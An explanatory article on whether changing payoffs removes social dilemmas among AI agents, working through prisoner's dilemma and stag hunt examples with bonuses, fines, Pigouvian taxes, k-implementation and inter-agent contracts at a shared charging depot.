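# Whether changing agents' payoffs removes social dilemmas among AI systems

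## What is a social dilemma, and what does it mean to change its payoffs?

In a social dilemma, each participant does best by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it. For example, fishing fleets that each catch as much as they can may together empty a sea. Social dilemmas are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *game* consists of players, the actions available to each, and a number, called a payoff, for each player in every combination of actions. The players can be people, firms, states or AI agents, which are programs that book, buy or negotiate on behalf of a company or a user.

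The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess at each other's expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on the game theory of advanced AI systems, give it these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

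| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a hypothetical example of these payoffs, two delivery companies charge their electric vans at the same depot, and each has an AI agent that books the chargers. An agent cooperates if it books only the hours its vans need, and defects if it books extra hours as a reserve. When both cooperate, each company earns 3 (in thousands of dollars a week). When only one defects, its company earns 4 because its vans never wait, while the other company earns 0 because its vans stand idle. When both defect, chargers are reserved but unused for half the day, and each company earns 1.

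### Why both players defect

Suppose for now that each agent maximises only its own company's earnings and has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by hoarding. If the second agent hoards, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by hoarding. Hoarding earns 1 more in both cases. This makes it a *dominant strategy*, meaning a choice that is at least as good as every other choice whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. (Here it is always better, which makes it *strictly* dominant.) The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both hoard, and each company earns 1 when both could have earned 3.

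The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A player does not need to consider the other's character, intelligence or information, so better forecasting of the opponent helps neither player. A promise to cooperate does not help much either, since keeping it still lowers the player's payoff by 1.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. It is a weaker concept than dominance and applies to many more games. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players defect, a player that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

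The usual measure of how good or bad an outcome is is *social welfare*, the sum of what the outcome is worth to the parties for whom the agents act. Mutual cooperation gives 6, either lopsided outcome gives 4, and mutual defection gives the lowest total, 2. Adding the numbers up is a debatable convention, because it treats a dollar to one company as equal to a dollar to the other and leaves out the people waiting for their parcels.

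### The stag hunt

Not every failure to cooperate has this structure. In the stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives typical payoffs:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

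Neither action is dominant here. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag should do the same, and one who expects the partner to wander off should take the hare. So the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag, but hunting stag is riskier. If *p* is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and taking the hare always yields 3, so stag is better only when *p* exceeds three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and treats both possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so takes the hare. Because the hare is better at even odds, game theorists call the inferior equilibrium *risk-dominant*. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit that raises the question of trust.

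The contrast matters because changing the payoffs can turn the first kind of problem into the second. Suppose the lone hoarder's earnings in the depot example fall from 4 to 2.5 and nothing else changes. An agent now earns more by cooperating with a cooperator than by hoarding, so the temptation to exploit a cooperator is gone and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But mutual hoarding is still an equilibrium, because agents may still fear being the only one to cooperate. It is also the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the other agent is equally likely to cooperate or hoard, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and hoarding earns 1.75. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other agent cooperates is above two thirds.

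### What a payoff stands for

In game theory, a player's payoff stands for everything the player cares about in an outcome, not only money. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to give away. Both funds value every dollar that goes to fighting global warming at 2 units, whoever gives it. Each values every dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units. If both give to the climate, the outcome is worth 40,000 units to each. If both clean their streets, it is worth 30,000 to each. If only one gives to the climate, the outcome is worth 20,000 to that fund and 50,000 to the other. The funds face a prisoner's dilemma because their goals differ, even though neither is selfish.

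Adding that the players may be kind therefore does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs should already include any kindness, and if they leave it out, they are wrong. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, illustrates this with a small bargaining experiment. One person proposes to split a sum of money either equally or 90 to 10 in their own favour. The other can refuse the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. If both care only about their own money, the first should propose 90 to 10 and the second should accept, since a tenth is better than nothing. Laboratory subjects in experiments of this type often offer much more than a tenth, and often turn small shares down. Experimenters at first took this as a failure of the theory. Weibull replies that they had set the amounts of money but only guessed the subjects' preferences. A responder who would rather both get nothing than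 accept a tenth is playing a different game, even though the money is the same. If the proposer knows this, the theory predicts an equal split.

Weibull accordingly distinguishes three things: the rules about who can do what and when, the material consequences, and the players' preferences over the whole course of play. Some theorists would like to do without the preferences by defining payoffs directly from behaviour. Lehtinen (2011) argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that choices cannot define payoffs in this way.

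The separation matters in practice for AI agents because an agent acts on behalf of someone else. The *material payoff* is what an outcome is worth to the developer or user the agent acts for, which in the depot case is the company's earnings. The *objective* is what the agent is trained or instructed to maximise. The two have coincided so far in the depot, but they don't have to. "Developer" here means whoever sets the objective and can revise it, including a delivery company that rents a model from someone else and writes its instructions.

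Strictly speaking, a game with different payoffs is a different game. Changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma therefore replaces it with an easier game rather than solving it. This is a cheat only if the replacement takes no effort or resources, so the main question is who can change the payoffs and why they would.

### Consequences, objectives and rules

Changing the incentives of AI agents can mean changing the consequences for their developers, changing the agents' objectives while leaving the developers' material payoffs the same, or changing the rules under which the agents interact. Only the first two change the payoffs of the interaction itself, so they are the ones to examine when asking whether new payoffs can remove a dilemma. Changing the rules is the alternative to compare them with.

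The old method is to change the consequences of each choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with soldiers who all run because each reasons that their own presence will not decide the battle. When an army shoots deserters, standing to fight is no worse for the individual soldier than running. Thomas Hobbes used the same logic to justify the state, as a body that punishes promise-breaking severely enough that people do better by keeping their promises. At the depot, the owner could charge companies for hours that they book and do not use. The charge would reduce a company's earnings, so an agent that maximises those earnings would have a reason to stop hoarding, without any change to the agent itself.

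*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies such arrangements systematically. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the Nobel memorial prize for it in 2007. It starts from a desired result and looks for a game that produces it, whereas ordinary game theory starts from a game and works out what the players will do. A *mechanism* is a rule that attaches consequences, such as payments or fines, to what the players do or report. An auction is a mechanism, and so is the depot's charge. The main difficulty is usually that the designer lacks information the players have. The depot owner does not know how many hours each company really needs, and a company that gains by exaggerating will exaggerate, so a good mechanism must also make it in each company's interest to report honestly.

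The mechanism designer takes the players' preferences as given. With people there is little choice, since an employer can pay a booking clerk a bonus for restraint but cannot directly make the clerk care about the rival firm's vans. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that economics has treated tastes as beyond argument, whereas the builders of AI systems have to specify what their agents aim at.

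The two delivery companies could each instruct their agents to maximise the combined earnings of both firms. Both agents would then assign the same value to each outcome: 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one hoards, and 2 if both do. Cooperating would be the dominant strategy, since it yields 6 rather than 4 when the other agent cooperates and 4 rather than 2 when it hoards. This removes the dilemma between the agents, but the companies' earnings still follow the original table. If only one company rewrites its agent's instructions, that agent will cooperate with a hoarder and its company will earn 0. Choosing the agents' objectives is therefore a separate game between the developers, who may or may not gain by choosing a cooperative one.

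That difficulty doesn't arise in Conitzer's closest example, in which two self-driving cars of the same make meet on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, yet both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. The manufacturer writes the algorithm for both cars, so it can commit both to driving defensively, whereas no single party writes the algorithms for the two delivery companies.

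Setting an agent's objective is also less exact than writing a number in a payoff table. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that rewards to an AI agent need not cost any money, but that its preferences emerge from training and are unknown to whoever designs the rewards. Even an objective close to the common good may help little. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's score is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, and the other then does best to drop to 5. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each scores 2. The bonus of 4 is large on a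 scale of 7, but the same result holds on longer scales, where the bonus is small relative to the quality at stake. The agents' aims can therefore be arbitrarily close to the common good, in relative terms, and still produce the worst outcome.

Changing the rules, most commonly by repeating the game, leaves the payoffs for a single encounter unchanged. Suppose the agents meet every week, with no known last week, and each cooperates until somebody hoards, then hoards forever. Let γ be the weight that a company puts on next week's earnings relative to this week's. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Hoarding now brings 4 once and 1 in every week after, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more. This is not a demanding condition for a firm that expects to be in business next month.

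Information can have a similar effect. If each company can read the other's program before the agents act, both can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and neither gains by submitting anything else. But letting one agent move first and the other respond doesn't produce cooperation in a single encounter, because the second mover still gains by defecting, and the first can foresee this and defects too.

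When new rules work, they make cooperation possible, but it isn't the only stable outcome. Hoarding in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and hoarding unconditionally is still an equilibrium when the programs are visible. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms have tended to end in mutual defection in experiments with both set-ups.

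## How large must an outside payment or fine be, and who bears the cost?

The depot's owner cannot rewrite the delivery companies' software, but it could pay the companies when their agents book only the hours they need, or fine them when their agents book more. How much this costs and who pays depend mostly on whether the owner can take money from the companies or only give it to them.

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what all the players do. The players believe the outsider will pay, but the outsider cannot change the rules, forbid an action or collect a fine. Examples include a network manager who must work with existing communication protocols and a broker at somebody else's auction.

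An outcome is a combination of actions, one for each player. Player i gets Uᵢ(x) in outcome x before any outside payment, and the outsider promises to add Vᵢ(x), which is never negative. The players now face a game in which player i gets Uᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(x). Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that nobody uses a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some particular alternative and sometimes worse.

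The promises *implement* a set of outcomes if at least one outcome survives the removal of dominated actions and every surviving outcome is in the set. They are a *k-implementation* if the outsider pays at most k in each surviving outcome. The price of the set is the lowest k for which a k-implementation exists (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such k). The outsider pays only what it promised for the outcome that occurs, so a promise for an outcome that never happens costs nothing, however large it is.

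For a single target outcome z, the price is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where z₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in z. In words, take the most that each player could gain by departing from the target while the others stick to it, and add these gains up. The formula holds for any finite game in which every player has at least two actions.

The first half of the proof is that the outsider must pay at least the sum of what the players would forgo by playing z. For z to be the only surviving outcome, each player's action in z must be dominant, so it must be at least as good as any alternative when the others also play their part. The outsider therefore has to make up whatever each player would otherwise forgo, and paying for other actions would only raise that amount. The second half is that the outsider needs to pay no more than this sum. It can pay exactly these amounts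 in z and promise large payments to any player that does its part while somebody else does not. These promises make the target action better in all the remaining cases, but because everybody then plays z, the outsider never has to make the large payments.

### The price of mutual cooperation

When both agents at the depot cooperate, each company earns 3 and could earn 4 by hoarding. The best gain from deviating is 1 for each, so mutual cooperation costs 2. The owner must also promise at least 1 to a company that cooperates alone, because that company would otherwise get 0 where hoarding would have brought it 1. It never pays this second sum. If the owner pays each company 1 for joint cooperation and promises 2 to a lone cooperator, the payoffs become:

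| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now dominant because it is as good as hoarding against a cooperator and better against a hoarder. If the promise to the lone cooperator were exactly 1, the two actions would tie in every case. But an agent still loses nothing by hoarding when the other cooperates, so the outcomes in which only one agent cooperates are still Nash equilibria, and the scheme works only because agents avoid dominated actions. An owner can avoid relying on this by adding a cent to each bonus for joint cooperation, which makes cooperating strictly better whatever the other agent does.

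Spending 2 raises the companies' depot earnings from 2 to 6. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) get the same numbers in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, using the example of two bank robbers in Al Capone's gang whose payoffs are the years of prison they avoid. Capone promises each robber money worth one year in jail if both keep silent, or two years if he keeps silent and his partner testifies. Both keep silent, which saves them four years in all and costs Capone the equivalent of two. Eidenbenz and colleagues define the *leverage* of the outcome as the gain in the players' welfare minus what the outsider spends.

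In other dilemmas the price can exceed the gain, because the price depends on how tempting it is to defect from the target outcome, not on how bad mutual defection is. Suppose a lone hoarder earned 5.5 instead of 4. The two companies would still earn the most in total by cooperating (6, compared with 5.5 if one hoarded), but the price would be 5 and the gain only 4. An owner that weighed the price against the companies' extra earnings would not pay, and the companies would hoard.

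The payment is not lost, because the companies receive it. In the original game, each company's income rises from 1 to 4 and the owner loses 2, so the three together gain 4. The size of the bonus determines who gets the gain from cooperation, and somebody has to be willing to fund it. The temptation to hoard returns every week, so the owner has to pay $2,000 each week, or about $104,000 a year. The weekly payment also grows with the number of players. With ten companies, each of which could gain 1 by hoarding while the other nine cooperate, the owner has to pay 10.

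### A bonus for joint cooperation alone

It is tempting to drop the promise to the lone cooperator, since the owner never pays it, and to offer a more generous bonus for joint cooperation instead. Suppose the owner pays each company 1.5 when both cooperate and nothing otherwise:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

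This is a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium because 4.5 is more than 4, but mutual hoarding is still one because an agent that stops hoarding alone goes from 1 to 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating earns 4.5*p* on average and hoarding earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only when *p* is above two thirds. When *p* is one half, hoarding earns 2.5 and cooperating earns 2.25, so hoarding is risk-dominant. The owner therefore cannot count on cooperation, even after offering 3 in total, which is more than the price of 2.

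Raising the bonus lowers the required probability only gradually. For a joint bonus of *b*, that probability is 1/*b*, so it is one half for a bonus of 2 and one tenth for a bonus of 10. No joint bonus, however large, removes the bad equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates alone doesn't receive it. A fine can also leave the bad equilibrium in place. If the owner fines a company 1.5 only when it hoards against a cooperator, the result is the earlier stag hunt in which a lone hoarder earns 2.5.

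### Outcomes that cost nothing

Every term in the price formula is zero if no player can gain by departing from the target, so the price is zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium. An outsider that can only give money therefore cannot get mutual cooperation for free in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can in a stag hunt. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, the outsider can promise 3.5 to anyone who hunts stag when the partner does not. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does, so both hunt stag and the outsider pays nothing.

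Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate the result with two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself, and sharing halves the payoff:

| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. Picking fast is now dominant for agent 1, which gets 13 rather than 4 if agent 2 picks fast, and 6 rather than 2 if agent 2 picks slow. Picking slow is dominant for agent 2, which gets 4 rather than 3 if agent 1 picks fast, and 12 rather than 6 if agent 1 picks slow. The agents therefore pick different providers, so the outsider owes nothing.

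However, the outsider has decided which agent gets 6 and which gets 4, and could have reversed this by swapping the promises. A fairer outsider could toss a coin and privately recommend a provider to each agent, so that both expect 5. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that recommendations backed by suitable promises can implement this kind of arrangement at no cost whenever each agent would want to follow its recommendation if the other did. But the agents here only needed to settle who uses which provider, and the outsider didn't have to pay them to avoid sharing one because neither wanted to share.

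The same free promises can do harm. Eidenbenz and colleagues give the two robbers a third option, a full confession, which sends both to prison for four years whatever the other man does. The police chief offers a robber who confesses two years off if his partner testifies against him, or freedom and a share of the loot worth another year if his partner stays silent. These offers make confessing the dominant choice, so both men confess and each serves four years instead of three. Neither condition is met, so the chief gives up nothing. Mutual confession was already an equilibrium because once one man confesses, the other can't shorten his own sentence.

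These players all work out which action is dominant, whereas many AI agents learn from repeated play. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to no-regret learners, which in the long run do as well on average as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. A mediator pays such a learner a small amount for playing its part in the target equilibrium and compensates it when others depart from theirs. No fixed total budget is enough if play continues long enough, but the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. When a one-shot game is repeated for T rounds, the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as many rounds cut it to a tenth.

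That result covers targets that are already equilibria. Mutual cooperation at the depot is not an equilibrium, and the average payment there cannot shrink to zero. A learner that almost always cooperates with a cooperator could have earned 1 more per round by hoarding, so its regret disappears only if the payments average about 1 per round.

### Fines

An owner that can fine companies can get mutual cooperation without paying anything, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it charges a fine of F to any company that hoards, whatever the other company does. Against a cooperator, hoarding then earns 4 − F and cooperating earns 3. Against a hoarder, hoarding earns 1 − F and cooperating earns 0. Any fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation strictly dominant. Neither company hoards, so neither pays the fine, and each earns 3.

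Without a scheme, the companies would earn 1 each, so they do better under this threat. They would prefer the bonus, though, which brings them 4. The owner prefers the fine, which saves it 2 a week before the expense of monitoring the bookings.

A fine requires a power that Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider lacks, and a company may respond by taking its vans to another depot. The owner can partly get round this by charging for access. Suppose it charges each company 1.5 a week to use the depot and refunds the 1.5 to each one that does not hoard. In money terms, this is a fine of 1.5 on hoarding. Both companies have reason to sign up in advance, because the arrangement raises their earnings from 1 to 3. They might also reach such a deal without the owner by agreeing on payments between themselves.

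### Taxes equal to the harm

A fine of just over 1 is the smallest that works, but economists often recommend a larger one, equal to the damage that the action does to others. They call it a Pigouvian tax, after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou compares the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets out of it, with the social net product, which also includes its effects on everyone else. The two differ when other people receive a benefit for which the investor cannot charge, as when a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll. They also differ when other people suffer a harm without compensation, as when factory smoke damages buildings and raises a town's laundry bills. Pigou's remedy is for the state to remove the difference with "bounties and taxes". His examples include the special taxes that nearly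 all countries put on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the upkeep of roads.

A company that hoards at the depot gains 1 and reduces the other company's earnings by 3, either from 3 to 0 or from 4 to 1. A tax that makes each company bear the full loss it causes must therefore be 3, about three times the smallest fine that deters hoarding.

A fine of 1.5 and a tax of 3 work equally well if the payoffs are exactly those in the table, since either makes cooperation dominant. They differ when a company's need for charging hours varies. Suppose that in a busy week the extra hours would bring one company 2 instead of 1, while the other would still lose 3. A fine of 1.5 would no longer stop the first company from booking them, but a tax of 3 would. In an emergency the same hours might be worth 5. The company would then be right to book them and pay the tax, because it would gain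 2 more than the other company would lose. To set the tax at 3, the owner needs to know how much harm hoarding does, but not how much each company would gain by it.

A subsidy of 3 for every company that cooperates would also change the companies' behaviour, but it would cost the owner 6 a week. That is more than the 4 that cooperation adds and three times the cost under k-implementation.

Pigou wanted the state to act because the people harmed are often not party to any contract that could be rewritten to protect them. He also thought money was not always enough. Where many people's interests interlock, as in planning a town, he thought an authority might have to control building directly as well as pay for what it wanted.

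### Finding the cheapest scheme

The price of a single outcome is easy to calculate. But an outsider would often accept any of several outcomes, and it may pay much less if it doesn't insist on a particular one. Eidenbenz and colleagues construct a two-player game with four acceptable outcomes. Securing any specific one costs 11, while ensuring only that play ends in one of the four costs 2. In other games of this type, the saving can be arbitrarily large.

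Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that finding the cheapest scheme for a set of outcomes is NP-hard. If the claim is true, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof translated logical formulas into games so that a scheme costing at most 2 was supposed to exist exactly when the formula could be made true. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that such schemes also exist for formulas that can never be true. They could not repair the proof but still believed the claim. They also found a mistake in a fast algorithm that Monderer and Tennenholtz had proposed for a related problem, in which every outcome in the set has to survive. In one game, the algorithm returned a scheme that cost 5 when 3 would have been enough.

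The question stayed open until *Game Implementation* (2022) proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two players. This result concerns the worst case and does not matter in a game as small as the depot's. But an outsider dealing with agents that have thousands of possible actions may have to accept a scheme that costs more than necessary.

### What the outsider has to know and be able to do

All these schemes require the outsider to observe what the players do. The depot owner can see which hours a company booked and left unused. If an agent chooses at random, the outsider sees the action but not the odds behind it, unless it can read the agent's program. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that a system administrator who runs programs submitted by users could do this. In games with several stages, the payment needed also depends on whether the outsider can see what an agent would have done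 in situations that did not arise. Zhang and colleagues show that if it can, a constant cap on the payment per round is enough to steer learners to an equilibrium, but if it sees only the moves they made, the cap in general has to rise with the length of play.

The owner must also know the payoffs, since it calculated the bonus of 1 by subtracting 3 from 4. If the temptation might be as high as 2, the owner has to pay each company 2 to be safe, and its total bill of 4 equals the whole gain from cooperation. With a fine, the owner can set the amount higher at no extra cost, since nobody pays it. In some games where the players have private information about their own payoffs, no payment works, however large.

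The bonus or fine must be larger if the companies doubt that the owner will follow through. Suppose each company thinks there is only an even chance that the owner will pay. A bonus of 1 is then worth one half in expectation, so the owner must offer each company 2, and it pays 4 in total if it keeps its word. Similarly, a company that expects to pay a fine only half the time must face one above 2, but this still costs the owner nothing as long as the threat works.

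Even a credible outsider may have to make promised payments that it never expected to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention two possible causes, collusion among the players and failures in the system. Both can occur in their example of the two service providers. If the agents agree to pick the fast provider together, they collect a total of 16, including the promised 10, instead of the 10 they would get from the intended outcome. They can split the extra 6 at the outsider's expense. And if each agent independently picks the wrong provider one time in twenty, the supposedly free scheme costs the outsider 0.95 per round on average.

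Smaller promises avoid most of this. A promise of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 is just enough to make the intended actions dominant. Collusion then brings the agents at most 8 in total, less than the 10 they get by following the scheme, and the same rate of mistakes costs the outsider about 0.24 per round. The size of a promise doesn't affect what the outsider pays if the promise is never collected, but an outsider dealing with agents that may make mistakes or collude should promise only as much as is needed to make the intended actions dominant.

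A second outsider with different aims makes the result harder to predict. If Capone and the police chief both make offers to the robbers, they are also playing a game with each other, which Monderer and Tennenholtz leave for later work.

Finally, the players have to value what the outsider offers. Monderer and Tennenholtz express all payoffs in a common unit of money, so in their model a payment always counts. At the depot, the company receives the bonus, but its agent decides how many hours to book. An agent that aims to maximise the company's earnings will respond to the bonus. If the company has instead told its agent to make sure that no van ever waits for a charger, the agent will keep hoarding hours no matter how much the owner pays or charges the company, until someone there notices the money and changes the instructions.

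## Can the players remove the dilemma by paying one another?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people whose actions harm one another may not need payments or fines from an outside party. If it is clear who has the right to do what, and bargaining costs nothing, they can agree on the outcome with the largest total payoff and divide the gain.

Suppose first that only one of the two delivery companies can hoard hours at the depot. Hoarding brings it 1 and costs the other company 3, so the other company gains by paying it any amount between 1 and 3 to stop. If the first company instead needed the other's permission to book extra hours, it would offer at most 1, and the other would want at least 3. Nobody hoards in either case, and the rule only determines whether money changes hands. In an emergency week, when the extra hours are worth 5 to the first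 company, it hoards under both rules, because the other company would pay at most 3 to stop it and would accept any payment above 3 for permission. Bargaining therefore prevents wasteful hoarding and allows useful hoarding, just as the tax of 3 did.

In the actual dilemma, both companies can hoard, and both have to stop. Jackson and Wilkie point out in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000) that Coase was not explicit about the kind of agreement this requires.

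### A contract between the companies

One agreement that works is a contract under which a company whose agent hoards against a cooperator pays the other company 1.5. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same payment in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers. At the depot the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
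| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now strictly dominant, since it earns 3 rather than 2.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 rather than 1 against a hoarder. Any payment goes from one company to the other, so the contract needs no outside money, and neither company pays when both cooperate.

A fine of 1.5 that the owner collects only from a lone hoarder leaves mutual hoarding as an equilibrium. The contract does better because the money goes to the lone cooperator, who no longer has to fear ending up with 0. The payment has to exceed 1 for two reasons. A hoarder gains 1 by exploiting a cooperator, and a lone cooperator loses 1 by not hoarding too. If a lone hoarder earned 4.5 instead of 4, the payment would have to exceed 1.5. The payment should not exceed 3, because a company would then earn more as the victim of hoarding than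 from mutual cooperation, and so would have a reason to make the other company look like a hoarder.

Both companies have to sign the contract, because if only one promised to pay, the other could still gain by hoarding while the first cooperated. Both have good reason to sign, since the contract triples their earnings and neither can benefit from the other's restraint without signing. Such a contract is harder to arrange in a larger group. If nine of ten companies sign, the tenth is still free to hoard, and if the contract requires all ten signatures, any company can block it.

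Someone must also enforce the contract. A company that has just hoarded would rather keep its 4 than hand over 1.5, and if it can refuse to pay, the payoffs are those of the original dilemma. A court could order the payment, or the depot's owner could hold a deposit from each company. The court or the owner would need to see the bookings, but the owner would not have to supply any money or decide what the companies should do.

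### When each company writes its own offers

So far we have taken the companies' contract as given. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) ask which payments players would choose to promise if each pursued its own advantage. In their model, all players simultaneously announce binding offers, which can depend on every player's later actions, including those of the player making the offer. Everybody sees the offers, nobody can refuse a payment, and then the players choose their actions. The players know each other's payoffs, and writing and enforcing the offers costs nothing, so the usual explanations for a failed bargain do not apply.

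Jackson and Wilkie begin with two people who can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other person gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and by Coase's reasoning each should pay the other to contribute.

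But each can do better than that by combining several promises. Suppose player 1 first promises to return anything player 2 has offered, which cancels player 2's offers. Player 1 then promises player 2 a very large sum if player 1 contributes, to make sure that player 1 will not contribute. Finally, player 1 promises player 2 slightly more than 1 if player 2 contributes alone. Player 2 gets slightly more than 0 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so player 2 contributes. Player 1 gets almost 3, compared with 2 if both had contributed.

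Player 2 can use the same strategy, so neither will settle for less than about 3. They can't both get 3, because the best outcome is worth only 4 in total. Whatever fixed offers they make, at least one player would want to change its offer. The players don't settle on the efficient outcome, even though a contract that supports it is available and free, because each would rather write a contract in its own favor.

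The same reasoning gives a test for other two-player prisoner's dilemmas. Subtracting what one player would get from mutual defection from the players' total when only the other defects gives the most the defector can earn by buying cooperation. If this is more than a player gets from mutual cooperation, stable offers cannot support mutual cooperation. In the depot game it is 4 − 1 = 3, the same as each company earns from mutual cooperation. Stable offers can therefore just support cooperation, for instance if each company promises to pay the other 1 whenever it hoards and the other cooperates. If a lone hoarder earned 4.5, buying the other's cooperation would bring it 3.5. Mutual cooperation would then no longer be stable, although it would still give the companies 6 in total, compared with 4.5 when only one hoards.

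Jackson and Wilkie find that letting players freely offer to pay one another leads to efficiency in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and in some markets where firms compete on price, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good or in markets where firms compete on quantity. Such offers can also make outcomes less efficient, since some games have an efficient equilibrium only when the players cannot pay one another.

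Promising payments works better with three or more players, because some equilibrium is then efficient, provided that the original game has an equilibrium without randomisation. In a two-player game, either player can cancel the other's promised payments by promising to pay them back. With three players, no single player can cancel what the other two have promised each other, and those promises can be arranged so that nobody gains by changing their own. Inefficient equilibria can also survive, so the players may still fail to reach an efficient one.

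### Restricting the offers

Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where unrestricted offers fail, people will tend to develop institutions such as limits on the terms of a contract. The economist Hal Varian had already proposed a scheme with such limits in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (1994). In a prisoner's dilemma, under his compensation mechanism, each player may offer only a sum that it will pay if the other cooperates. The players see both offers and then act.

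At the depot, an agent that receives an offer of 1 or slightly more will cooperate, whatever the other agent does. Each company gains 3 from the other's cooperation, whether or not its own agent hoards, so the offer is worth making. Both companies make it, both agents cooperate and the two payments cancel, which leaves each company with 3. If a lone hoarder earned 4.5, the companies would have to offer 1.5, but cooperation could still be an equilibrium, because a company that withdrew its offer would be the lone cooperator and get 1.5 instead of 3. Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, the same game has no stable cooperation. The difference is that Varian's players cannot attach payments to their own actions, so they cannot commit themselves to defecting or cancel the other side's offers.

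James Andreoni and Varian tested the mechanism in a laboratory in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). Each subject could take a smaller sum or give a larger one to their partner. They first played without offers and then in rounds where each could offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation rose from roughly a quarter of choices to about half, though the theory predicts that everybody cooperates. Andreoni and Varian found signs that the subjects' tastes for cooperation and fairness affected how they responded to the payments. For example, a person may turn down an offer that seems stingy even if it covers what they would gain by defecting, while a program that maximises earnings would not turn it down for that reason.

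### Payments between learning agents

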